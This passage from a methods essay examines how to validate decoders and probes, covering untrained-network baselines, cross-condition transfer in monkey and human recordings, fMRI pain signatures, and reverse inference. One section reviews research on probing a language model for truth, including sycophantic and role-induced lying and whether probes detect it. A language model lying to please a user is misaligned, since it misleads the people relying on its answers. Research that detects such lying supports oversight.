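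A researcher who tests 20 concepts at 12 layers runs 240 tests and should expect about 12 false positives at a threshold of 0.05. The simplest correction divides that threshold by 240. A permutation test needs at least 4,799 shuffles, rather than the usual 100, to reach a p value that small.

An untrained network can contain real information about the label, a harder problem that correction does not solve. Its random layers still receive the words, and a linear probe can often recover information about those words. The paper therefore replaces the shuffled labels in the permutation test with 100 randomly initialized networks. For film reviews, probes on every layer of the trained BERT performed well above chance, but none was statistically distinguishable from the probes on random networks. For parts of speech, only the probes on the middle layers were distinguishable.

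In these failures, the probes found too little beyond what the words and the architecture already provided, but BERT may still have the information. In another test, the paper probed the model Pythia-160m for the locations of named places, keeping its learned word embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens before the first layer) and randomizing the later layers. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance in latitude and longitude, and the outputs of the random layers explained about 38%. The trained model's final layers did clearly better than this baseline.

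Other possible comparisons include partly trained networks and randomly rotated activations. Rotation is useless as a control for the accuracy of a standard linear probe, because the fitted weights rotate with the activations and the accuracy stays the same.

The untrained baseline depends on the reference set. If a probe for apology uses texts about the weather as its reference, an untrained network may separate the two almost perfectly by vocabulary, leaving the trained model little room to do better. The baseline would be close to chance with minimal pairs in which no single word marks the concept. The gap between a trained and an untrained network can therefore change when only the non-concept texts change, so it is comparable across studies only if they use the same reference population.

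## Held-out reference populations

The direct way to find out how a decoder responds to an unfamiliar kind of input is to test it on a kind that was absent from its training. Permutation tests and matched reference sets don't show this. Neuroscientists have long run such tests, but mostly to learn whether a brain region represents something the same way under different circumstances, rather than to check their choice of reference.

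### Training in some conditions and testing in others

In brain imaging, the usual version is called cross-classification or cross-decoding. Soto and Narasiwodeyar (2023), in *Improving the validity of neuroimaging decoding tests*, give the example of a classifier that learns to tell male from female faces seen from the front, using activity in a brain region. The experimenter then tests it on the same faces turned to one side, without refitting it. If accuracy is above chance, researchers usually conclude that the region represents sex similarly across viewpoints.

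A short calculation shows how much an axis can turn before such a test fails. Suppose that the averages of the two classes lie a distance d apart in both conditions, and that activity varies around them with standard deviation σ in every direction. Let c be the cosine of the angle between the axis in the training condition and the axis in the new one. If the threshold is in the right place, accuracy is Φ(d/2σ) in the training condition and

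Φ(c × d/2σ)

in the new one. When d is four times σ, the decoder is 97.7% accurate in training. In the new condition, it is 84.1% accurate if the axis has turned by 60 degrees, 50% if it has turned by 90, and 15.9% if it has turned by 120. When d is eight times σ, an axis 60 degrees away still gives 97.7%. Good transfer is therefore weak evidence that two axes are the same, especially when the classes are far apart.

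As with a reference shift, transfer can also fail because the threshold is wrong for the new condition, even though the axis's direction has not changed. If the new condition shifts both classes by the same amount along the axis, accuracy can drop to about 50% while the AUC stays the same. Reporting both accuracy and AUC therefore distinguishes a misplaced threshold from an axis that doesn't separate the classes.

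### Averaging over every choice of conditions

The result of a transfer test depends on which conditions the experimenter leaves out. In *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020) therefore average the decoder's performance over all choices of left-out conditions, and call the average cross-condition generalization performance. As *Neural representational geometries reflect behavioral differences in monkeys and recurrent neural networks* explains, ordinary cross-validation trains and tests on every condition, so the decoder only has to generalize to new trials. The cross-condition test also requires it to generalize to new conditions.

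In their experiment, two monkeys saw one of four abstract pictures on each trial and had to either release a button or keep holding it. Correct responses to two of the pictures earned a reward. After every 50 to 70 trials, the rules changed without warning. The correct action reversed for all four pictures, and the reward changed for two of them. The four pictures and two sets of rules, called contexts, gave eight conditions.

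There are 35 ways to divide eight conditions into two groups of four. Three of these divisions correspond to the context, the reward and the correct action. For each division, Bernardi and colleagues trained a linear decoder on three conditions from each side, tested it on the remaining condition from each side, and averaged the score over all 16 choices of the two test conditions.

This score needs a different null model from ordinary decoding. If the average responses to the eight conditions lay at random positions in a space of several hundred dimensions, a linear decoder could still learn almost any of the 35 divisions. Shuffling the labels destroys all the differences between conditions, so it can't represent this case. Bernardi and colleagues instead moved the eight averages to random positions, keeping the total variance among them. They kept the original trial-to-trial variation around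 each average, but shuffled which cell it belonged to. In such data, context is decodable but its transfer score is 50% on average. Repeating the procedure shows how far the score can differ from 50% when the conditions line up by chance.

The recordings covered 1,378 neurons in the hippocampus and two parts of the prefrontal cortex. After the picture appeared, an ordinary decoder identified the context from activity in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex with about 90% accuracy, but transfer accuracy was at chance. Just before the picture appeared, ordinary accuracy in the anterior cingulate cortex was similar, and transfer accuracy was about 80%. In that same period, a decoder could identify the previous action from activity in the hippocampus, but it did not transfer.

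Bernardi and colleagues trained a small artificial network to report whether a handwritten digit from 1 to 8 was odd or even, and whether it was greater than 4. Decoders could read all 35 divisions of the digits from the network's last hidden layer almost perfectly, but only the two divisions the network had learned to report transferred better than the random arrangements.

Their evidence that transfer matters for behavior is less convincing. When the monkeys made mistakes, the transfer score for context fell by 0.107 in the hippocampus and by 0.069 and 0.065 in the two prefrontal areas. The estimated drops in ordinary decoding were 0.069, 0.063 and 0.053. These drops were not reliable, but their uncertainty was about three times as large, and in the prefrontal areas they were nearly as large as the drops in transfer. The data therefore do not show that transfer is more closely related to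 behavior than ordinary decoding is.

Transfer is easiest when the averages for different conditions form a flat shape. *Cerebellar output shapes cortical preparatory activity during motor adaptation* illustrates this with conditions arranged in a ring. If the ring is flat, a decoder that learns to separate top from bottom on the left side will also work on the right, but it may fail if the ring bends into further dimensions. *Generalizable Representation Geometry for Grating Stimuli in Primary Visual Cortex* reports that, in recordings from mouse visual cortex, decoders trained on a limited range of stripe orientations could generalize to others, and that their success was related to the dimensionality and curvature of the responses.

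### Transfer with the sign reversed

A score far below 50% means something different from a score near 50%. In *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position*, Chericoni, Diao and colleagues (2026) recorded 726 neurons in 21 people with epilepsy, who used a joystick to chase one or two fleeing "prey" across a screen. Chericoni and colleagues trained a linear decoder to tell whether the participant's own marker was on the left or the right. They then sorted the same recordings by the prey's position and tested whether the decoder could tell which side the prey was on. They did the same with gaze direction in a few participants. The "chosen" prey is the one the participant went on to catch.

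| Decoder trained on | Tested on | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Own position | Chosen prey | 0.73 |
| Own position | Unchosen prey | 0.32 |
| Chosen prey | Unchosen prey | 0.26 |
| Gaze | Own position | 0.79 |
| Gaze | Chosen prey | 0.62 |
| Gaze | Unchosen prey | 0.44 |

Left and right were equally common, so the decoder that scored 0.32 would be 68% accurate if every answer were reversed. Its axis carries information about the unchosen prey, but with the opposite sign. The score of 0.44 did not differ reliably from chance, so there is no evidence that the gaze axis transfers to the unchosen prey in either direction. Chericoni and colleagues distinguished these two results by using a two-sided test. A test only for accuracy above 0.5 would have counted both as failures.

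The cause of the reversal is less clear, because the positions on the screen were correlated. Suppose the cells respond only to the participant's own position, with average activity L on the left and R on the right. If the chosen prey is on the participant's side 75% of the time, the average activity with that prey on the left is 0.75L + 0.25R, and the gap between left and right is 0.5(L − R). If the unchosen prey is on the participant's side only 40% of the time, the gap is −0.2(L − R). The axis then reverses even though no cell responds to either prey. In regression models that allow for correlated positions, 26% of neurons were tuned to the chosen prey and 19% to the unchosen one. But the transfer analysis used plain firing rates, which combine the effects of all the positions.

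Averaging can hide a reversal. If a decoder scores 0.9 on half of the left-out conditions and 0.1 on the other half, its average is 0.5, the same as for a decoder that learned nothing. *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex* (Wójcik, Stroud and colleagues, 2026) includes a model in which every score is reversed. The model's cells respond only to combinations of color and shape. For example, a cell might respond strongly to blue squares and green diamonds, and weakly to green squares and blue diamonds. A decoder trained on squares learns that a strong response means blue, so it is wrong about every diamond. A linear decoder trained on both shapes performs at chance, so ordinary decoding would suggest that the activity is unrelated to color.

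### Generalization to a second stimulus set

Wójcik and colleagues also tracked transfer in real neurons as two macaques learned a rule. The monkeys saw a color, which indicated one of two contexts, and then a shape. The combination predicted whether they would receive a reward. After the monkeys had learned the rule with blue and green, the experimenters added pink and khaki, one indicating the same context as blue and the other the same context as green. They trained a decoder to tell the contexts apart with one pair of colors and tested it on the other pair, then swapped the pairs and averaged the two scores.

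Over weeks of training with the new colors, transfer between the pairs rose to the level of ordinary decoding of context, which did not change reliably. The correlation between the cells' context preferences in the two color pairs rose from −0.15 early on, which was not reliably different from zero, to 0.37 at the end. The experimenters moved their electrodes before every session, so these figures compare different samples of cells and do not show that individual cells changed their preferences.

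Some codes may never transfer fully. Johnston, Fine and colleagues (2023), in *Semi-orthogonal subspaces for value mediate a tradeoff between binding and generalization*, analyzed 929 neurons from five reward-related brain regions in macaques that chose between gambles on the left and right of a screen. They compared the direction in which activity changed with the value of the left offer to the corresponding direction for the right offer. In all five regions, the two directions were less aligned than noise alone would explain, but in four they were more aligned than unrelated directions would be.

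Johnston and colleagues argue that this partial agreement is useful. If value were coded along the same axis for left and right offers, other brain regions could not decode which value belonged to which offer. If the axes were perpendicular, nothing learned about the value of left offers would carry over to right offers. If they are right, an intermediate transfer score can accurately describe the code rather than reflect a poor estimate of a single axis.

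### An objection to cross-classification

Soto and Narasiwodeyar argue that successful cross-classification proves much less than researchers often assume. A change of context can leave the activity that represents a property unchanged, alter it to some degree, or alter it completely. Accuracy above chance in a new context rules out only a complete change.

Brain imaging adds a further problem because each voxel pools many neurons. Suppose one voxel contains 30 cells that respond to male faces seen from the front and 10 that respond to female faces seen from the front, plus another 30 and 10 that respond to the same faces in profile. A second voxel has the male and female numbers swapped. No cell responds to both views, but each voxel responds identically to both, so a classifier trained on one view transfers perfectly to the other. Pooling cannot make transfer fail when the neurons respond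 identically in both contexts, because the voxels then do too, apart from noise.

To show that this happens in practice, Soto and Narasiwodeyar scanned the primary visual cortex, where earlier research had established that the coding of a line's orientation and that of its position depend on each other. Cross-classification gave strong evidence for the false conclusion that position coding tolerates changes in orientation, and some evidence for the false conclusion that orientation coding tolerates changes in position.

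They recommend a second test for evidence against invariance. The simplest version is to check whether accuracy drops when the context changes. A finer version, the decoding separability test, is to check whether the distribution of the decoder's scores changes. If transfer is above chance and the second test shows no change, they conclude that the representation is probably tolerant or invariant. If transfer is not above chance and the second test shows a change, they conclude that it is probably sensitive or specific to its context. They treat the other two combinations as inconclusive.

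The finer test is clearly more sensitive in the earlier calculation. With classes eight standard deviations apart, turning the axis by 60 degrees halves the gap between the average scores but lowers accuracy only from almost 100% to 97.7%. However, in *Invariant versus context-specific representation of face shape and motion*, Hosseini and Soto (2026) planned to use the finer test but left out the results because they found that their implementation might be biased toward finding a change. They relied on the drop in accuracy instead.

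They scanned 12 people who watched videos of artificial faces whose shape and motion varied independently. The two accuracy tests suggested that the fusiform face area represents shape and motion invariantly, whereas the occipital face area's representation of shape depends on motion. When the motions also differed in facial pose, which confounds motion with shape, more of the results suggested invariance.

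The argument about pooling is weak when an experimenter records cells individually or a researcher reads every unit in a layer of an AI model. The argument about the two extremes and the warning about confounds still apply. A confound present in both the training and test conditions transfers along with the concept. For example, a decoder that tells faces from houses by the houses' straight edges will also classify bookcases as non-faces, because they have straight edges too.

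### Leaving out one reference population at a time

All of these experiments replaced both sides of the comparison. Wójcik and colleagues replaced blue and green together, and Bernardi and colleagues left out one condition from each side. With equal numbers on each side, accuracy is the average of the share of concept inputs that the decoder flags and the share of reference inputs that it rejects (its specificity). An accuracy of 75% could therefore mean that the decoder flags every new concept input but fails to reject half of the new reference inputs, or that it misses half of the new concept inputs and rejects every new reference input.

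An experimenter can isolate the reference by holding the concept set fixed:

1. Choose several kinds of non-concept input, such as houses, clocks, hands and food, and set aside some of the concept inputs for testing.
2. Leave out one kind. Fit the decoder to the remaining concept inputs against equal numbers of the other kinds, and fix its threshold.
3. Measure the share of test inputs that the decoder flags, separately for the concept and for every kind of non-concept input, using new samples of the kinds that were in training.
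4. Repeat the procedure, leaving out each kind in turn.

The two-cell example illustrates possible results. The concept has average activity (2, 2), and the reference populations have averages of (0, 0) for A, (0, 2) for B and (2, 0) for D. As before, each cell has variance 1 and the correlation between the cells is 0.5. The decoder is a linear discriminant with its threshold halfway between the concept average and the average of the training references.

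| Left out | Direction | Concept inputs flagged | Trained references flagged | Left-out reference flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1) | 71.8% | 28.2% | 4.2% |
| B | (0, 1) | 84.1% | 15.9% | 84.1% |
| D | (1, 0) | 84.1% | 15.9% | 84.1% |

When B is left out of training, the decoder uses only the second cell, whose average is the same for B and the concept, so it flags B as often as the concept. Across the three rounds, the decoders flag an average of 57% of the left-out inputs, but this average doesn't describe any one population. The separate rates are more informative, and the highest matters most for a claim that the decoder detects the concept.

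A left-out population may also be easy or hard to reject for reasons unrelated to its absence from training. The decoder rejects A without training on it because A is farther from the concept than B or D is. B and D are hard even for a decoder trained on all three references, which flags 35% of each. Comparing 84.1% with 35%, rather than zero, shows how much of the failure comes from leaving the population out. The other comparison is the false-alarm rate on new samples of the trained references, which measures error without any reference shift.

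The direction itself is a less useful measure in this design. Suppose that there are K kinds of reference input with averages m₁ to m_K, and that m̄ is the average of these. If w is the difference of means against all of them, leaving out kind k gives

w + (m_k − m̄)/(K − 1)

The change shrinks as K grows, whatever the cells represent. If w and m_k − m̄ are perpendicular and equally long, leaving out one kind turns the axis by 27 degrees when there are three kinds, but by only 3 degrees when there are 21. Axes may therefore agree across the rounds only because their training sets overlap. Fitting the decoder against each kind separately avoids this problem.

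The number of kinds also limits what a perfect record can establish, no matter how many pictures of each kind are used. Suppose the experimenter draws five kinds at random from all those of interest, and the decoder rejects each one when it is left out. If we treat the rounds as independent, the 95% upper limit on the share of kinds the decoder would fail to reject is 1 − 0.05^(1/5), or 45%. With 20 kinds, the limit is 14%. In practice, experimenters choose the kinds by hand, so these limits may be too low.

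### Truth probes in new domains

Transfer tests on probes that separate true statements from false ones have given conflicting results, which Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) summarize in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*. Levinstein and Herrmann (2024) found that probes trained on affirmative statements failed on negated ones. Azizian and colleagues (2025) reported that truth directions for different tasks were nearly perpendicular. Liu and colleagues found that accuracy fell by about 25% when they trained on a single dataset and tested on others, but that probes trained on more than 40 datasets transferred reliably.

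The failure on negated statements could be another reversal. Bürger and colleagues explained it with a two-dimensional truth subspace, and a simplified version shows how a reversal can occur. Suppose the average activity for true statements minus that for false ones is g + p for affirmative statements and g − p for negated ones, where g and p are perpendicular. A probe trained on affirmative statements then transfers partly to negated ones if p is shorter than g, not at all if they are equally long, and with its sign reversed if p is longer. Training on equal numbers of both kinds of statement gives the direction g, which works for both.

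Ying and colleagues tested transfer more systematically, mainly in the language model Llama-3.3-70B. They used five kinds of truth (definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts about fictional worlds, and ethical judgments) and two kinds of lying.

- *Sycophantic lying.* The model first answers a question on its own. It then changes its answer to agree with a user who claims to be an expert.
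- *Expectation-inverted lying.* The prompt asks the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. A false statement is then what the user expects, so true statements count as lies.

Every probe had an AUC above 0.95 within its own domain. Probes trained on one of the five kinds of truth also worked well on the other four. This result slightly overstates how well they transfer, because Ying and colleagues had chosen the layer and the type of probe by their transfer among these same five kinds. These probes did not detect either kind of lying, with an AUC of about 0.55. A probe trained on expectation-inverted lying had an AUC of about 0.28 on the five kinds of truth. Reversing its scores would give 0.72, so it had learned something related to literal truth, but with the opposite label.

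A probe trained on all the domains together performed well on each of them. Ying and colleagues conclude that the model has truth directions that hold across domains, and that training on one domain fails to find them. But every domain was in the training data, so the result is evidence that one direction can separate the classes in all of them, not that it would transfer to a new domain. If seven domains had perpendicular truth directions, with the two classes eight standard deviations apart in each, the sum of the seven directions would separate the classes in every domain by 8/√7, or about three standard deviations, which gives an AUC of 0.98. A probe trained on six of these domains would still be at chance on the seventh, because the domains share no truth direction. Ying and colleagues themselves suggest that a general direction may be a sum of specific ones.

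One of their comparisons does leave out a whole domain. In the 70-billion-parameter model, probes trained on factual kinds of truth had an AUC of 0.74 on sycophantic lying in the base version and 0.62 in the version trained to act as an assistant. As with the monkeys learning new colors, the same test gave different results at different stages of training, so a transfer result for one version of a model may not hold for the next.

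Ying and colleagues also examined how well the angle between two probes predicts transfer. The ordinary cosine explained 56% of the variance in AUC across pairs of domains. They obtained 98% with a version that takes account of how activity varies in the test data:

(w_A · Σw_B) / √((w_A · Σw_A)(w_B · Σw_B))

Here w_A and w_B are the weights of probes trained on domains A and B, and Σ is the covariance of the test data from domain B. This quantity is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test inputs. Predictably, a probe transfers well when its scores agree with those of a probe fitted to the new domain, and researchers can calculate the correlation only if they have labeled examples from that domain. But it shows why a small cosine is hard to interpret. The activity in these datasets varied substantially along fewer than 100 of 8,192 dimensions, and differences between probes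 in the remaining dimensions lower the cosine while barely affecting the scores.

A probe that works in every domain may have found only one of several directions that do. Ying and colleagues fitted a probe to all the domains, removed its direction from the activations, and fitted another. Repeating this gave five mutually perpendicular directions, all with high accuracy across domains. After removing more of the shared directions, they still found directions that worked in one domain but were near chance in the others. In a smaller model, pushing the activations along most of the domain-specific directions shifted the model slightly toward correct answers to factual questions, while pushing along the general direction shifted it slightly away from them. The general direction may therefore be useful for detecting false statements without the model relying on it to answer correctly.

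These tests change the true and false statements together, so they do not isolate the effect of the reference. To isolate it, a researcher could keep one set of true statements about cities and leave out, in turn, false statements about the same cities, false statements containing a negation, and statements about fictional or invented places. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad ran something close to one round of this design when they tested their true-or-false probes on invented statements.

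## Telling one category from everything else

Testing a decoder on one left-out kind of input after another gives a separate false-alarm rate for each kind. A decoder that separates faces from houses shows discrimination, the ability to tell a concept from one alternative. Specificity concerns a stated range of alternatives, so it depends on which kinds the range includes and how common each one is. If kind k makes up a share q_k of the non-concept inputs, and the decoder flags a share f_k of that kind, then

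specificity = 1 − (q₁f₁ + q₂f₂ + …)

The same decoder with the same threshold can therefore have a specificity of 95% in one setting and 70% in another.

Brain imaging has an unusually long record of such tests. Some researchers publish a decoder as a fixed map with one weight per voxel, called a signature, and other laboratories apply it to conditions its makers never considered.

### A weight map for painful heat

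The best-known map is the neurologic pain signature, which Wager, Atlas and colleagues (2013) introduced in *An fMRI-Based Neurologic Signature of Physical Pain*. Twenty people felt heat on the left forearm at four levels, one warm but painless and three painful. Wager and colleagues averaged each person's brain activity at each level and fitted weights that predicted how much pain the person reported. The map's reference is therefore milder heat on the same patch of skin.

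In people left out of the fitting, a threshold of 1.40 on the map's scale correctly classified 95% of painful conditions and 95% of warm ones. The map also distinguished pain from waiting for the heat and from recalling it, but with thresholds of 0.36 and 0.54, each chosen to minimize errors in that comparison. The separate thresholds probably made little difference, because at 1.40 the map would still have identified about 95% of painful conditions and would have rejected waiting and recall at least as often as at the lower thresholds.

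A harder test involved 40 people who had recently gone through a romantic breakup and still felt rejected. They felt painful heat and harmless warmth, and looked at photographs of their former partner and of a friend. Wager and colleagues kept the same map and the same threshold of 1.40. The map correctly classified 85% of the painful conditions as painful. It also misclassified as painful 12% of the conditions with a friend's photograph, 22% of those with warmth and 27% of those with the former partner's photograph. Its specificity was therefore 88%, 78% or 73%, depending on which condition pain was compared with, and would be 80% if all three were equally common.

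The same paper reports 95% accuracy for telling pain from the former-partner condition in a forced-choice test, where the researcher compares two scans from the same person and labels the one with the higher score as pain. This comparison cancels differences between people, such as some people having high scores in every condition. Someone with only one scan cannot make this comparison, so the 85% and 73% figures are more relevant to a detection claim.

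### Eighteen studies and one cutoff

*Common and distinct neural representations of aversive somatic and visceral stimulation* (Van Oudenhove, Kragel et al., 2020) tested the map on a wider range of conditions, using scans of 15 people from each of 18 earlier studies. Six of the studies caused pain with heat, pressure or stretching of the rectum. The other 12 involved negative emotion or cognitive control, such as holding back a habitual response. The map's AUC was 0.93. At the chosen cutoff, its sensitivity (the share of pain scans it flagged) was 73%, or about 66 of 90, and its specificity was 92%, or about 166 of 180.

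Van Oudenhove and colleagues chose the cutoff that gave the highest overall accuracy on these same scans. With only one number to fit to 270 scans, this should not inflate the accuracy much. But it does affect the balance between the two error rates, because there were twice as many non-pain scans as pain scans. Suppose that scores are normally distributed with equal spread in both groups, and that the averages lie d standard deviations apart. If a share π of the scans show pain, the most accurate cutoff lies

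ln((1 − π)/π)/d

standard deviations above the midpoint between the averages. Van Oudenhove and colleagues report a d of 2.13. With a third of the scans showing pain, the formula gives a sensitivity of 77% and a specificity of 92%, close to the observed figures. With equal numbers of pain and non-pain scans, both would be 86%. Part of the high specificity therefore comes from the makeup of the collection.

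Sensitivity depends on the concept set in the same way. In a separate analysis of seven studies, Van Oudenhove and colleagues found that the map responded to every type of pain or discomfort they examined, but more strongly to some than to others. After adjustment for differences in overall signal strength, the average response was 0.13 in one study of painful heat and 0.04 in studies of stomach pain and of rectal discomfort. The studies also differed in stimulation length and in the baseline subtracted, so the type of pain may not explain the whole gap. Still, a cutoff suited to painful heat could miss much of the discomfort from internal organs.

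*A distributed brain response predicting the facial expression of acute nociceptive pain* reports that existing pain signatures could not predict people's facial expressions during painful heat. A brain map fitted to pain ratings may therefore predict other signs of pain poorly.

### Prevalence and the meaning of a positive result

Of the roughly 80 scans that the map flagged in the 18 studies, about 66 came from pain studies, so a positive result was right about 82% of the time. This share, called the positive predictive value, depends on prevalence, the share of all cases that show the concept. The relationship is simplest in terms of odds:

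odds of pain after a positive result = odds before × sensitivity/(1 − specificity)

With a sensitivity of 73% and a specificity of 92%, the last factor is 0.73/0.08, so a positive result multiplies the odds of pain by about nine.

| Share of cases that are pain | Share of positive results that are right |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 90% |
| 1 in 3 | 82% |
| 1 in 10 | 50% |
| 1 in 100 | 8% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.9% |

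If pain is present in 100 of 10,000 cases, the map flags 73 of those 100 and 792 of the other 9,900. Under the normal model above, switching to the most accurate cutoff for this prevalence would make about two thirds of the flags correct, but the map would then detect only 14% of the pain cases. Accuracy is also a poor target for a rare concept, since a decoder that never flags anything would be 99% accurate here.

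These calculations assume that the non-pain cases resemble those in the 12 control studies. If they include more conditions that the map misclassifies as pain, specificity falls, which lowers the positive predictive value.

### Signatures for negative emotion and for other people's pain

Researchers have built similar maps for other experiences and tested them against pain. In *A Sensitive and Specific Neural Signature for Picture-Induced Negative Affect*, Chang, Gianaros and colleagues (2015) showed people neutral and unpleasant photographs and asked them to rate how negative each one made them feel, from 1 to 5. They fitted a map to the ratings of 121 people and tested it on other people. They also applied the pain signature and some simpler measures of brain activity to the same test data.

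| Measure | Strongest against weakest negative emotion | High against low pain | Emotion against pain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative-emotion signature | 94% | 61% | 93% |
| Pain signature | 28% | 82% | 89% |
| Average activity in the anterior cingulate cortex | 55% | 75% | 51% |
| Activity in the visual network | 50% | 57% | 79% |

The percentages show how often each measure ordered the two conditions correctly, so 50% is chance. The pain signature scored 28%, so it tended to respond less to the most unpleasant pictures than to the mildest ones.

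Average activity in the anterior cingulate cortex, a region on the inner surface of each half of the brain, distinguished high pain from low pain 75% of the time, but distinguished pain from negative emotion no better than chance. An experiment that compared only levels of heat could have wrongly suggested that this activity was specific to pain.

The last row suggests caution about the two signatures, because the visual network distinguished emotion from pain 79% of the time even though it could not tell strong from weak negative emotion. People in the emotion condition were looking at photographs, while those in the pain condition were feeling heat, so a measure that responds to looking at pictures can separate the two conditions without any information about emotion. Chang and colleagues found that a version of their map fitted without the occipital lobe, where most early visual processing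 takes place, predicted emotion ratings as well as the original did. The map therefore doesn't need that region to track emotion, but the emotion and pain conditions are still not matched for visual input.

The evidence that the emotion signature does not respond to pain is also weaker than the 93% suggests. Its 61% accuracy in distinguishing high from low pain was not reliably above chance, but its response correlated with people's pain ratings across levels of heat, with an average correlation of 0.64. Pain was the only other unpleasant experience in this test, so the result mainly concerns how well the signature distinguishes emotion from pain.

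Seeing someone else in pain is a closer alternative to being in pain. In *Somatic and vicarious pain are represented by dissociable multivariate brain patterns*, Krishnan, Woo and colleagues (2016) gave 28 people painful heat, then separately showed them pictures of injuries to hands and feet and asked them to imagine the injuries happening to their own bodies. The pain signature distinguished high from low heat in every participant, but did not reliably distinguish more painful from less painful pictures (32% accuracy). A new map fitted to the ratings of the pictures distinguished the pictures with 100% accuracy and the heat levels with 64%, which was not reliably above chance. Across the brain, the weights of the two maps had a correlation of −0.03.

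Comparing levels within each condition is a better test than comparing heat with pictures. The direct comparison has the same weakness as before, because every picture requires looking at something. The pain signature's response fell well below zero for all the pictures, partly because they activated visual areas where the map has negative weights, so a photograph is easy to classify as not pain regardless of what it shows.

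Zhou, Li and colleagues (2020) later qualified the separation in *Empathic pain evoked by sensory and emotional-communicative cues*. They scanned 238 people looking at pictures of injured limbs, faces in pain, and similar pictures without pain. They fitted one map to distinguish painful from harmless pictures of limbs, and another to do the same for faces. Neither map responded to unpleasant pictures without pain, but both predicted how much pain people felt from heat in a separate dataset.

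Krishnan and colleagues found that a map for observed pain did not track felt pain, but Zhou and colleagues found that similar maps did. This may be partly because the maps were fitted using different comparisons. Krishnan and colleagues fitted theirs to differences in rated pain among pictures of injuries, whereas Zhou and colleagues used harmless pictures as the reference. The studies also differed in their instructions, pictures and participants, so their results cannot isolate the effect of the reference.

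### Breathlessness and finger tapping

In *The search for pain biomarkers in the human brain*, Mouraux and Iannetti (2018) argue that researchers had not tested pain signatures against the right controls. Pain is usually unpleasant, attention-grabbing and important for what a person does next, and so is the sound of fingernails on a blackboard. Unless the control stimulus matches pain on these properties, a comparison cannot show whether a brain response is related to pain or to one of the properties. They point out that sudden sounds and touches can evoke much the same large-scale brain responses as painful heat, and that such responses also occur in people who have been unable to feel pain since birth.

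Mouraux and Iannetti also distinguish selective responses, which are stronger or more likely when pain is present, from specific responses, which never occur without pain. Selectivity is a matter of degree. Nobody can prove that a response is specific in this sense, because that would require testing every condition without pain. Measuring specificity as a rate on a stated population avoids this problem, but it supports only a claim about that population.

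Later tests showed that the pain signature also responds to things other than pain. In *Investigating the specificity of the neurologic pain signature against breathlessness*, Harrison, Hayen and colleagues (2021) made breathing harder for 40 people by adding resistance to the air they inhaled, after a shape on a screen had warned them. In a separate task, the same people tapped their fingers against their thumb. The signature responded reliably to the breathlessness, the warning and the finger tapping, with average responses of 55, 53 and 70 on the signature's scale. The largest response was therefore to a harmless movement. A second group of 19 people also showed responses to breathlessness and its anticipation.

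The choice of baseline may have favored finger tapping, because Harrison and colleagues compared it with rest but compared breathlessness with easy breathing. More importantly, neither group received painful stimulation in the scanner. The scale of the responses depends on the scanner and the analysis, so without responses to pain for comparison, no one could tell whether any of them would have exceeded a threshold for pain. The study shows that a response above zero does not indicate pain, but it does not provide a false-alarm rate.

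Harrison and colleagues suggest that the earlier controls were easy to reject because emotion and pain involve quite different brain systems. Finger tapping and labored breathing share more with pain, including bodily sensation and preparation for action. None of the 12 control studies in the earlier test was chosen to examine such bodily states.

One part of the signature, in the dorsal posterior insula, did not respond positively to any of the three conditions. Harrison and colleagues propose requiring a response there as well. This might reduce false alarms, but they based the rule on these same data, so it needs a test on new conditions that include pain.

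### The dispute over the anterior cingulate cortex

Researchers can use the whole published literature as the reference instead of adding one comparison at a time, as Lieberman and Eisenberger (2015) did in *The dorsal anterior cingulate cortex is selective for pain*. They explain that a decoder trained to distinguish pain from no pain cannot show whether a region is better described in terms of pain or working memory, and that adding working memory to the experiment would still leave out every other candidate.

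They used Neurosynth, a database of words and brain activity locations collected automatically from 10,903 studies, to distinguish forward from reverse inference. Forward inference estimates how likely a region is to be active when a study involves pain, while reverse inference estimates how likely a study is to involve pain when the region is active. Many kinds of task activate the dorsal (upper) part of the anterior cingulate cortex, so forward inference alone cannot identify its function.

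Lieberman and Eisenberger examined eight points in the region and the terms "pain", "executive", "conflict" and "salience". At seven of the points, activity had a statistically reliable association with "pain", and the z-score (a measure of how strong the evidence for an association is) was higher for "pain" than for the other three terms. They concluded that the region is selective for pain.

Yarkoni (2015), who created Neurosynth, rejected this conclusion in *Still not selective*. A z-score can be large even if the probability of pain given activity is low, because it grows with the number of studies as well as with the strength of the association. To calculate that probability, a researcher must also choose a starting probability, which is how likely pain is before the activity is known. The word "pain" appears in about 3.5% of the studies in Neurosynth. With that starting probability,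 the probability of pain given activity is at most 15–20% anywhere in the brain, and no more than 10% in most of the dorsal anterior cingulate. If the starting probability is 50%, the same data give about 70–90%.

The website used 50% for every term so that users could compare rare terms with common ones. Lieberman and Eisenberger acknowledged that probabilities calculated this way could not be taken literally, and based their tests on z-scores instead. But Yarkoni shows that using the actual frequencies can also change the ranking of terms. About 18% of the studies use the word "motor", which makes it substantially more probable than "pain" throughout the region, even though its z-scores are lower in most of it.

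In a reply titled *Pain in the ACC?*, Wager, Atlas and colleagues took one of the seven points that Lieberman and Eisenberger had linked to pain, found 647 studies that reported activity within 8 millimeters of it, and read the titles and abstracts of the first 240 to identify their topics. Only 12% were about pain, while half were about cognition.

A rough calculation shows how the two sides could reach such different conclusions from one database. If the 12% holds for all 647 studies, about 78 of them were about pain. Lieberman and Eisenberger counted 410 studies that used the word "pain". On these figures, about 19% of pain studies reported activity near this point, compared with about 5.4% of the others, a ratio of 3.5. If half of all studies were about pain, activity there would raise the probability that a study was about pain from 50% to 78%. Because the actual share is just under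 4%, activity there raises the probability only to 12%. The calculation assumes that the studies that used the word "pain" are the same ones that studied pain, which is only approximately true.

The evidence therefore supports the claim that pain studies report activity there more often than the average study does. But it doesn't justify inferring pain from the activity, because at least seven in eight of the studies that reported it were about something else. The dispute is largely about which collection of studies to use as the reference, and using a balanced collection instead of the published one changes the question being tested.

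Neither collection is a representative sample of brain activity outside the laboratory, because researchers choose which topics to study. Yarkoni notes that pain could be ten times as common in real life as in Neurosynth. The 5.4% also depends on the collection, because it is an average over every other topic. If a larger share of the other studies had used tasks that activate this region, the ratio of 3.5 would be lower, even though the region's response to pain would be the same.

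### Probes as monitors

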